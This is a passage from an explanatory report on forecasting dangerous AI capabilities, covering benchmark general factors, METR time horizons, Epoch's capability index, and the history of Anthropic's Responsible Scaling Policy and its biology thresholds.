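The *p*^*k* formula is sometimes too optimistic. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on artificial tasks of different lengths and found that a *p*^*k* curve fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight links. A constant error rate would predict 76% on sixteen links, but the model succeeded 13% of the time.

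For software tasks, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar rule in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent's risk of failure is the same at every moment, doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. The tasks it completes 80% of the time should then be about 3.1 times shorter than those it completes 50% of the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found them to be four to six times shorter. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on, but Zhao proved that this cannot be concluded from such data, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. Zhao's analysis of repeated attempts found no sign of falling risk and some evidence of rising risk in five leading models, under assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. The constant-risk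 formula explains why scores jump, but it is a poor way to calculate when a particular model will become dangerous.

### Predicting a jump in advance

The hardest case for a forecaster is a task on which every existing model scores at chance. Snell and colleagues found a way to get some notice. They fine-tuned small models, meaning that they trained them further on examples of the task, and saw that the skill then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared. They fitted the curve

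*E*(*D*) = *a*(log *D*)^*b* + *C*

where *D* is the number of examples, *E* is the level of text-prediction error at which the skill appears, and the other letters are constants. Extending the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning.

The researchers made forecasts from models with 3 billion parameters and checked them against models with 7 and 13 billion. They measured notice by how much more computing power it took to train the first model with the skill than the best model behind the forecast:

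| Task | Notice (multiple of training compute) |
|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 4.3 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3.9 |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) | 2.3 |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 1.9 |

If the computing power used in a company's largest training runs quadruples every year, a factor of 4 gives a year's notice and a factor of 1.9 gives about five and a half months. The company in the earlier example needs five months. But better methods can make a skill appear earlier without more computing power. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model beat chance although two models more than twice its size had not. Even an existing model can improve suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to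 work step by step.

Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the skill would appear at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no larger Llama 2 model to test the prediction. They warn that the method may work less well for agents that must combine many skills, as many dangerous tasks require.

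Forecasting a skill is easier once models occasionally succeed at it, and better measurement can reveal those early successes. Hu et al. (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used a finer-grained test to detect very low success rates. Before training a small model, they predicted its programming score almost exactly. But they also found some skills whose growth sped up in a way the usual formulas could not fit.

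Researchers can also look for warning signs inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting points. Each learned to continue repeated patterns in text, and the timing closely tracked when a simpler internal mechanism had appeared, typically about 15% of a training run earlier. In a second experiment, Howe blocked the skill from developing. The simpler mechanism still appeared in all ten runs, giving a false alarm each time, while a stricter combination of signs gave no false alarms. The method works only if researchers already know which mechanism comes first, and nobody knows this for skills like planning a cyberattack.

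Forecasts are generally more accurate for broad averages than for particular skills. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier research that could predict models' overall BIG-Bench performance from their training compute, but not their scores on individual tasks.

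## Studies of whether AI skills rise together

Broad averages are easier to forecast than single skills. If skills rise together closely enough, a company could follow one average score and know roughly how close its models are to each capability threshold. Several researchers have measured how closely skills rise together, using a method that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests.

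### How to extract a general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explained the pattern. To look for the same pattern in AI, researchers put scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescale every column to an average of zero and a standard deviation (spread) of one, so that tests with widely scattered scores don't dominate. Then they calculate the correlation between every pair of tests, which is 1 if the scores rise together in a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 if they have no straight-line relationship.

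Next they find the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the variation among models as possible. Statisticians call this the first principal component. If all the correlations are positive, all the weights are too, and researchers treat the sum as a general factor. When *K* tests all correlate with one another at the same level *r*, the general factor's share of the total variance (the spread squared) is

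share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, the first factor explains (1 + 4 × 0.8) / 5 = 84% of the variance in scores. If the tests are unrelated, it still explains 20%, and more in a small sample, because some correlations arise by chance. To allow for this, researchers shuffle each test's scores separately, which removes any real link between tests, then recalculate, and repeat this thousands of times. They usually accept a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor in 95% of the shuffled tables.

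### How strong the general factor is

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded the factor reflects achievement, like the knowledge a student has built up, and found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A strong general factor therefore doesn't establish that models have the core of general intelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

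Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, found an even stronger factor in a much smaller sample of 19 models. It accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores on five tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40–60%.

The "fall" in the paper's title is a decline over time in the general factor's share, measured on four of the tests. The share was 92% among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models released after September 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty. It would do so more often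 with four models, so the 64% figure is weak evidence of anything, including a decline. On all five tests, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, with seven models in each, which is better evidence of a decline but still weak.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on the five tests. The leftovers had an average correlation of −0.24, but the subtraction would produce almost the same number by itself. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so their leftovers must roughly cancel out, and five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −1/4. The result is therefore weak evidence for Krakauer's reading that models gain some skills at the expense of others. Which leftovers go together is more informative. Competition mathematics goes with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with coding,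 so there may be some narrower skills beneath the general one.

Later evidence suggests that the general factor has persisted since reasoning models arrived. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on 12 tests from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Some configurations were the same model with different settings. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance, close to the 81% that the formula above gives for the average correlation of 0.79.

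Zhu's main interest was in four "economic" tests, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps, such as operating a computer from the command line. Before analysing the data, Zhu set numerical thresholds for four hypotheses:

- The general factor would hold more than half of the variance that tests share. It held 74.5%.
- The factor would follow release dates, and adjusting for those dates would lower its share by at least 15 percentage points. The first part held, but the second failed narrowly, with a fall of 14.9 points. The uncertainty range ran from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, so the data barely test this part.
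- The economic tests would form a factor of their own. They did not.
- Several factors would predict a model's score on an economic test better than one average would. They did, but only slightly. The typical error fell from 0.474 of the spread to 0.433, and the advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods.

The third result supports using a single score, since even tests built to resemble real jobs rank models in mostly the same order as academic tests do. But on economic tests that Zhu had left out when calculating the score, its error was almost half the spread.

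Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites one analysis that found three factors in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 tests, and attributes such differences partly to the rule for deciding when a factor counts. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried several structures on more than 4,000 models from a leaderboard of six tests. They found that a general factor plus a separate factor for each test predicted individual answers better than a general factor alone, and that as models grow, they can improve on one test while getting worse on another. Many of the models were modified copies of a few originals, so the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

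In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (September 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. If reasoning and knowledge were separate skills, scores on two reasoning tests should correlate more strongly than scores on a reasoning test and a knowledge test. But the two correlations were often equally strong. This held for models released both before and after October 2024, which is further evidence that AI skills have not generally separated.

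Unlike skill tests, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests often ranked models in quite different orders, and the correlation between two such tests was sometimes near or below zero. A company that has made its model refuse requests about biological weapons therefore shouldn't assume that it also refuses requests about hacking, even if the model's skills in the two fields rose together.

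The scoring method also affected the results. Scores on tests judged by an AI model tended to correlate with one another whatever the tests were meant to measure, so part of the correlation between tests may come from their design. Desai and colleagues used only tasks that a model completes in a single reply, which excludes the long chains of actions involved in a cyberattack. They also didn't remove the general factor, so they could have missed smaller differences between skills.

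### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The factor studies need models that have all taken the same tests, which is a problem when tests become too easy within a year or two. The research organisation Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale of general ability even if they have few tests in common. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration with Google DeepMind. It gives each model an ability *C*, and each test a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and assumes that

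score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If the steepness, *α*, is 0.2, a model 10 points below the difficulty scores 12%, and one 10 points above it scores 88%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit the known results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests.

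The original version of the index used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and Epoch AI has since expanded it to 41 tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the leading models' scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, if one test is 14 points harder than another, the leading models reach 50% on it about a year later, as with the skills described earlier whose thresholds are at different heights.

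Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do. Still, on tests with more than 40 results, the index accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some of its prediction errors follow a pattern. Several Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

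Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captured about half of the variance in the data behind the index. This figure isn't directly comparable to Krakauer's 90%, because Epoch AI used many more tests, including much harder ones, and had to estimate missing scores. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness".

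Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one component dominates. In a "deep" world, improving a single underlying ability makes a model better at every task. In a "contingent" world, skills are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Language models trained on ordinary web text once overtook specialised programs at many tasks, which fits the deep explanation. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go but could do nothing else, fits the contingent one. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

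The two worlds would produce similar test scores but call for different safety precautions. In a deep world, a model could become dangerous in biology even if its developer trained it only to write software, so every general improvement would be a reason to retest every dangerous skill. In a contingent world, a developer could hold back a dangerous skill by leaving out the relevant training, and its own training plans would be the best guide to which skills to expect. Epoch AI suggests telling the two apart by testing models on something unusual that none of them has trained on, but this is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on.

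### Similar growth from very different levels

Correlations show whether models that are better at one task are also better at another, but not how far apart in time the skills arrive. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) comes closer to measuring that gap. A model's time horizon is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had previously found that the horizon for software tasks was doubling every few months. The 2025 paper uses published scores from nine benchmarks to estimate horizons in other fields.

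| Field | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

If one skill's time horizon is 50 times shorter than another's and both double every four months, the lagging skill needs log₂(50) = 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months, to reach the leader's present level. This matches METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. On a logarithmic scale, the two skills would rise in parallel, with a correlation of 1, but reach any given horizon almost two years apart. If both doubled every two months, the gap would be 11 months.

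Two skills can be perfectly correlated even if they grow at different rates. Over two years, a skill that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold. The logarithms of both skills rise in a straight line over time, so their correlation is 1.

METR warns that individual estimates are noisy. It had to estimate how long humans take on many tests, and it had few tests in fields where models do badly. Some of the gap in computer use may come from a narrow bottleneck, since inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined for one benchmark. If better tools fixed the clicking problem, the horizon could jump without any change in the model's general ability.

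METR's later *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still reports similar exponential trends at different levels, and METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate of how quickly the time horizon for software has doubled since 2023 to every 131 days (4.3 months).

AI hacking ability has grown at a comparable rate. A Lyptus Research study, covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, used METR's method with ten security professionals and found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Its estimate three months earlier had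 been eight months, and two newer models have since exceeded the faster trend. A forecast that assumed a fixed growth rate would therefore have been out of date within months.

### What a correlation hides about timing

Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, which makes any two tests look closely related. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings on its benchmarks, but cautions that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. METR's software results, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu cites a similar effect from model size on another leaderboard, where adjusting for size lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

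Removing the trend doesn't settle whether skills will arrive together, though. The trend reflects real progress, and skills that improve over the same years may well reach their thresholds together. But shared progress produces a high correlation whether the skills arrive in the same month or five years apart.

The range of models in a sample also changes the correlation without changing how well anyone can predict a skill. If *s* is the spread of models' scores on a test and *e* is the typical error when predicting those scores from general ability, then

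*r* = √(1 − *e*²/*s*²)

The same error of 4 points gives a correlation of 0.98 in a sample with a spread of 20 points, but 0.60 in a sample of similar models with a spread of 5. A company judging its next model needs to know the error, which can't be worked out from the correlation alone.

Rearranged, the formula gives the error as a share of the spread, √(1 − *r*²). Even a correlation of 0.9 leaves an error of 44% of the spread. To convert this to months, suppose the spread of a dangerous skill among models equals ten months of progress, and the errors follow a bell curve. As in the earlier examples, the company needs five months' notice. The last column shows how early it would have to act on the general score to get that notice 95% of the time.

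| Correlation with general score | Error as share of spread | Error in months | Act when the skill seems this far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 68% | 6.8 | 16 months |
| 0.80 | 60% | 6.0 | 15 months |
| 0.90 | 44% | 4.4 | 12 months |
| 0.95 | 31% | 3.1 | 10 months |
| 0.99 | 14% | 1.4 | 7 months |

If the company instead waited until the general score implied that the model would become dangerous in five months, it would have too little time in half of all cases. At a correlation of 0.9, the model would already be dangerous in about one case in eight.

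The same error weakens quick safety tests that compare a model's benchmark scores with those of an already cleared model. At a correlation of 0.9, two models with identical general scores would typically differ on the dangerous skill by about 62% of the spread in that skill, or six months of progress in this example.

### Biology and hacking tests

The studies above mostly tested models on mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. *Safetywashing* (2024) is a partial exception. It compared models' general ability with their scores on questions about biology, chemistry and hacking that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. The correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for hacking. By the formula above, the prediction errors are 48%, 59% and 51% of the spread.

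So dangerous knowledge rises with general ability, about as closely as scores on Zhu's economic tests do. But someone who can answer questions about a pathogen may still be unable to grow it, and thresholds concern what a model enables people to do. Tests of practical skills are harder to compare. *FUSE* (2026) describes existing evaluations of dangerous capabilities as specific to one company, limited to one skill, or reported as separate measurements that can't be combined into a single profile. To measure whether dangerous skills rise together, researchers would need results for many models on the same practical tests of biology, hacking and AI research.

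Of the dangerous AI skills, hacking is the furthest along. Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities contains almost no hacking tests, so its *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 to create a separate hacking index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that one model was about seven months ahead of the hacking trend on an early version of this index. An index for one field can show a jump like this, but it can't show whether hacking is improving faster than other skills over the long run, because Epoch AI rescales each field's index to rise at the same pace as the general one.

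### Using a general score as an alarm

A general score is most useful for deciding when to begin direct tests. It takes few resources to produce and covers many models, and an unexpected rise is a reason to check every dangerous skill, including those that still seem far off. If a company knew roughly what score corresponded to each threshold, the general score could also give some warning that several dangerous skills might arrive together. Finding those scores requires testing earlier models directly for the dangerous skills, so the general score can't replace direct tests altogether.

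A general index score gives poor warning of a skill that improves separately from others. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index score despite being very capable in its field. For instance, a model trained mainly on biological data could be dangerous while ranking below ordinary chatbots. A general-purpose model can also become unusually strong in one field if its developer trains it heavily there, as Anthropic did with coding. The developer knows about that training before anyone sees a benchmark score, so it can schedule direct tests of the related dangerous skills during training.

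## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the first biology threshold

Developers can use a general score to decide when to start testing for dangerous skills, but someone still has to decide which results call for which safeguards. Anthropic first tried to do this in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, which it has since rewritten twice. Each version suits a different pattern in how dangerous skills arrive. The policy's first real test came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to help a novice make a biological weapon.

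### One ladder for every danger

Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 was for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous skills that were still too unreliable to be much use to an attacker, and Anthropic put its best model, Claude 2, at this level. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

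Either skill was enough to move the whole model to the higher level, where it needed every safeguard. This works well if dangerous skills arrive together, because detecting one triggers all the protections. If they arrive separately, the first skill triggers some safeguards against dangers that may be years away, and the second triggers nothing new because the model is already at the higher level.

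The testing rules relied on capabilities growing gradually. Anthropic promised to test a model each time its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) quadrupled, and also every three months to catch improvements made after training. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would trigger a warning when a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

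In the worst case, a model passes the trigger level just after one test and quadruples its effective compute before the next. It is then a factor of 6 / 4 = 1.5 away from danger. If effective compute quadruples every six months, the model covers that distance in less than two months, leaving very little time to build safeguards. The scheme therefore also depended on Anthropic's promise to pause training whenever the safeguards were not ready. With that promise, the margin had to cover only the time between tests. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

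Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy changes that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It judged the risk to be minimal because skills were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

Anthropic also could not say much about the higher levels, because biosafety levels refer to pathogens that exist, whereas nobody had built an ASL-4 model. So Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 and tests for its warning signs before it trained any ASL-3 model.

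### A threshold for each danger

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its ladder of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with separate capability thresholds, keeping the ASLs mainly as names for sets of safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. That model needed ASL-3 protection against both misuse and theft. A model that crossed the threshold for automated AI research needed at least the ASL-3 protection against theft. Anthropic set no threshold for hacking and promised only to keep assessing it.

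This arrangement works well when dangerous skills arrive separately, since each danger triggers only the safeguards it requires. OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide the dangers in a similar way. OpenAI rates a model separately on biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement, so a model can be rated High in one area but not the others. Google DeepMind sets separate Critical Capability Levels for different dangers.

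The 2024 policy also required Anthropic to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. For biology, this rule turned out to matter more than the wording of the threshold.

Anthropic also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which made late warnings more likely. It had finished one round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work. A fourfold rise in effective compute would still trigger tests sooner. In the earlier example, where a skill grows by one unit a month and safeguards take two months, the longer interval raises the margin needed from 5 units to 8.

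In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, which partly kept its promise to define the next level in advance. By May, it had some tests for the threshold, but it described its work on the threats at that level as preliminary and had not defined most of the ASL-4 safeguards.

### Testing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic uses rule-out tests and rule-in tests. A model that does badly on a rule-out test is too weak to be dangerous, so the test can clear it. A rule-in test can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but it is much harder to run because it usually involves measuring how much the model helps real people. Most of the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 come from rule-out tests.

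In the most realistic test, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had calculated that the risk would remain acceptable if the model multiplied people's scores by 2.8 or less, and that a factor of 5 or more (or a "raw uplift" of 0.8) would mean significant additional risk.

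People with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those with Sonnet 4 and 63% for those with Opus 4. That gave Opus 4 an uplift of 2.53, just inside the acceptable range. Every participant also made critical mistakes. But Anthropic reports the averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups with a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points. Moving only the internet group's average across that range changes Opus 4's uplift from 1.7, which is acceptable, to 5.3, which is significant.

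The trial also could not have measured an uplift above 4, even for perfect plans, because the internet group scored 25%. Since no model could have reached the factor of 5, the trial could not show by that measure that a model was dangerous, though it could help to clear one.

Other tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Mark set by Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-planning trial | Uplift up to 2.8 acceptable, 5 or more significant | 1.70 | 2.53 |
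| Long virology task 1, best of five attempts | Below 50% clears the model, above 80% suggests it has crossed | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2, five attempts | Same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons answered at expert level | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that works and also evades suppliers' screening | Success for at least one pathogen | None | None |

Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one virology task and scored in the undecided range on the other. It did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous model, which had scored 18, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Another test used virology questions that included images. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average of 22.1% on that test, so Anthropic could no longer use it to clear any new model.

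Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days testing the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon but still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. As in the earlier example of a model with one weak step, such a model could quickly become dangerous if it improved at a few stages.

Anthropic also tested versions of the models saved at different points in training. Some did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so these skills did not improve together even within one model's training. To be cautious, staff included the scores from all the versions in the report to the executives who made the decision.

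Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. It kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. It was confident that neither model had reached the higher threshold, partly because an outside expert who spent two days on the question found Opus 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 at helping specialists design new weapons.

### Acting on doubt

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the release, says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users and Claude write and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. When testers repeated their harmful biology requests with the ASL-3 safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful answer. Anthropic also used more than 100 security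 controls to guard against theft of the model weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes the weights hard to steal unnoticed because the files are so large.

Anthropic could act in time because it began preparing before tests showed a need. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it started putting the standard in place because it expected future models to need it, even though Sonnet 3.7 did not. Staff were already building the classifiers and monitoring systems in October 2024, seven months before the release, according to the company's policy log.

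Anthropic needed those seven months, because the tests alone would have given too little warning to build safeguards in time. Sonnet 3.7, released about three months before Opus 4, had an uplift of 1.53 in the planning trial. Opus 4 covered about four-fifths of the distance from there to the 2.8 mark, although trials this small give only a rough idea of the pace. If Anthropic had waited until the tests first gave cause for concern, and building the safeguards had still taken seven months, it would have had to delay Opus 4 until about December or release it without the safeguards.

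Two months later, in July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said this was a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The two companies used different tests and were left with the same doubt, which makes it less likely that Anthropic's doubt came only from its own methods.

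### A zone of ambiguity

More testing did not resolve the doubt. In February 2026, nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic (2026) described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, with ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

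Delays of this kind are likely wherever quick, inexpensive tests can only rule out danger and slow, expensive ones are needed to confirm it. Suppose that a laboratory study takes a year and a company releases a better model every four months. By the time the results arrive, the tested model is three generations old. If the results show no danger, they are little evidence about the newest model. If they do show danger, the company has been exposed to it for up to a year, unless it put safeguards in place before the results arrived.

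Comparing each new model with the last one is quicker but can hide a slow crossing of a threshold. Anthropic had this problem with a set of questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, which it used as a weak sign that a model was approaching the higher threshold. Opus 4 averaged 45%, a small gain over Sonnet 3.7's 41%. But the test's designers expected human experts to score only about 10%, and nobody knew what score would be dangerous. Anthropic warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which gradual changes mask the crossing of an important threshold.

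*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon a model has removed. This resembles Pistillo's proposal to test for component skills. The added levels would give a company something definite to report while the larger question remained open. But someone would still have to decide whether a model had removed an obstacle, and the laboratory trial shows how hard that can be.

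### The end of the promise to pause

The same ambiguity was one reason Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

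Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the public case. Second, politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and government action on safety had been slow. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. In a report Anthropic cites, the research organisation RAND says that security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

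Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, adds the argument that the world may end up less safe if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, because the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore lists what it will do regardless of what others do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow some of the industry recommendations only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a set of nonbinding safety goals.

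Well before this, critics had accused Anthropic of retreating. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an online post from May 2025, pointed out that companies' safety plans are voluntary and that the United States has no binding rules for the most advanced AI. That month, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but its first policy, in 2023, already allowed for competition. That policy said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have had to consult governments first and explain itself publicly as far as possible. Version 3 extends this narrow exception to ordinary competition, and does so in advance, since Anthropic says the situation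 it fears has not yet arisen.

Anthropic remains free to pause, as it stated in an April 2026 update. But a company is least likely to pause when its rivals are close behind, which is when a prior promise would have made the most difference. OpenAI's two-week halt to some of its training in August 2026 shows that a company can stop briefly on its own, but it is weaker evidence that one could stop for a year or more, as the highest security standards might require.

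Without a guaranteed pause, the safety margin again has to cover growth in capabilities while safeguards are being built, as well as between tests. A company could compensate by widening the margin or by building safeguards further in advance. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards in advance, but outsiders can't easily judge the margins under its current policy, because Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

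### The higher biology threshold

The policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and is close to the threshold that was in doubt for Opus 4. CB-2 concerns new ones, and Anthropic has changed its wording more than once:

| Wording | Who would get the help | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially improve their ability to develop weapons |
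| In use for Claude Mythos Preview | Attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significantly help them make or obtain weapons and use them |
| July 2026 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Replace the world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |

The middle row comes from *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic then revised the higher threshold on May 26, 2026, saying the new version better tracked the threat it was worried about. The August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the period up to July 15, came out under the new wording.

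Almost any good reference tool "helps" an expert team to some extent, so a threshold based on help invites argument about how much is significant. The new wording has the advantage of identifying a particular obstacle, because it asks whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic puts the number of such specialists in the hundreds, and describes the weapons in question as capable of causing an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

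But the change also affected how close the next model came to the threshold. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, but admitted that the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If the threshold required only that a model significantly help an expert team, that admission would almost be enough to conclude that Mythos 5 had crossed it. The old and new versions describe somewhat different teams, so it is not certain that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old one. Still, a developer that rewords a threshold as its models approach it should publish its verdict under both wordings, so that readers can see whether the new wording changed the result.

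In practice, Anthropic again took precautions while still in doubt. It introduced protections against new weapons as well as known ones. When it launched Fable 5, which it assessed together with Mythos 5, it blocked almost all questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains why being more selective is hard. Dangerous work and ordinary research can each look like the other. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, from toxic components of snake venom. Taking precautions while in doubt therefore causes little disruption only when the safeguards are narrow, as they were for Opus 4.

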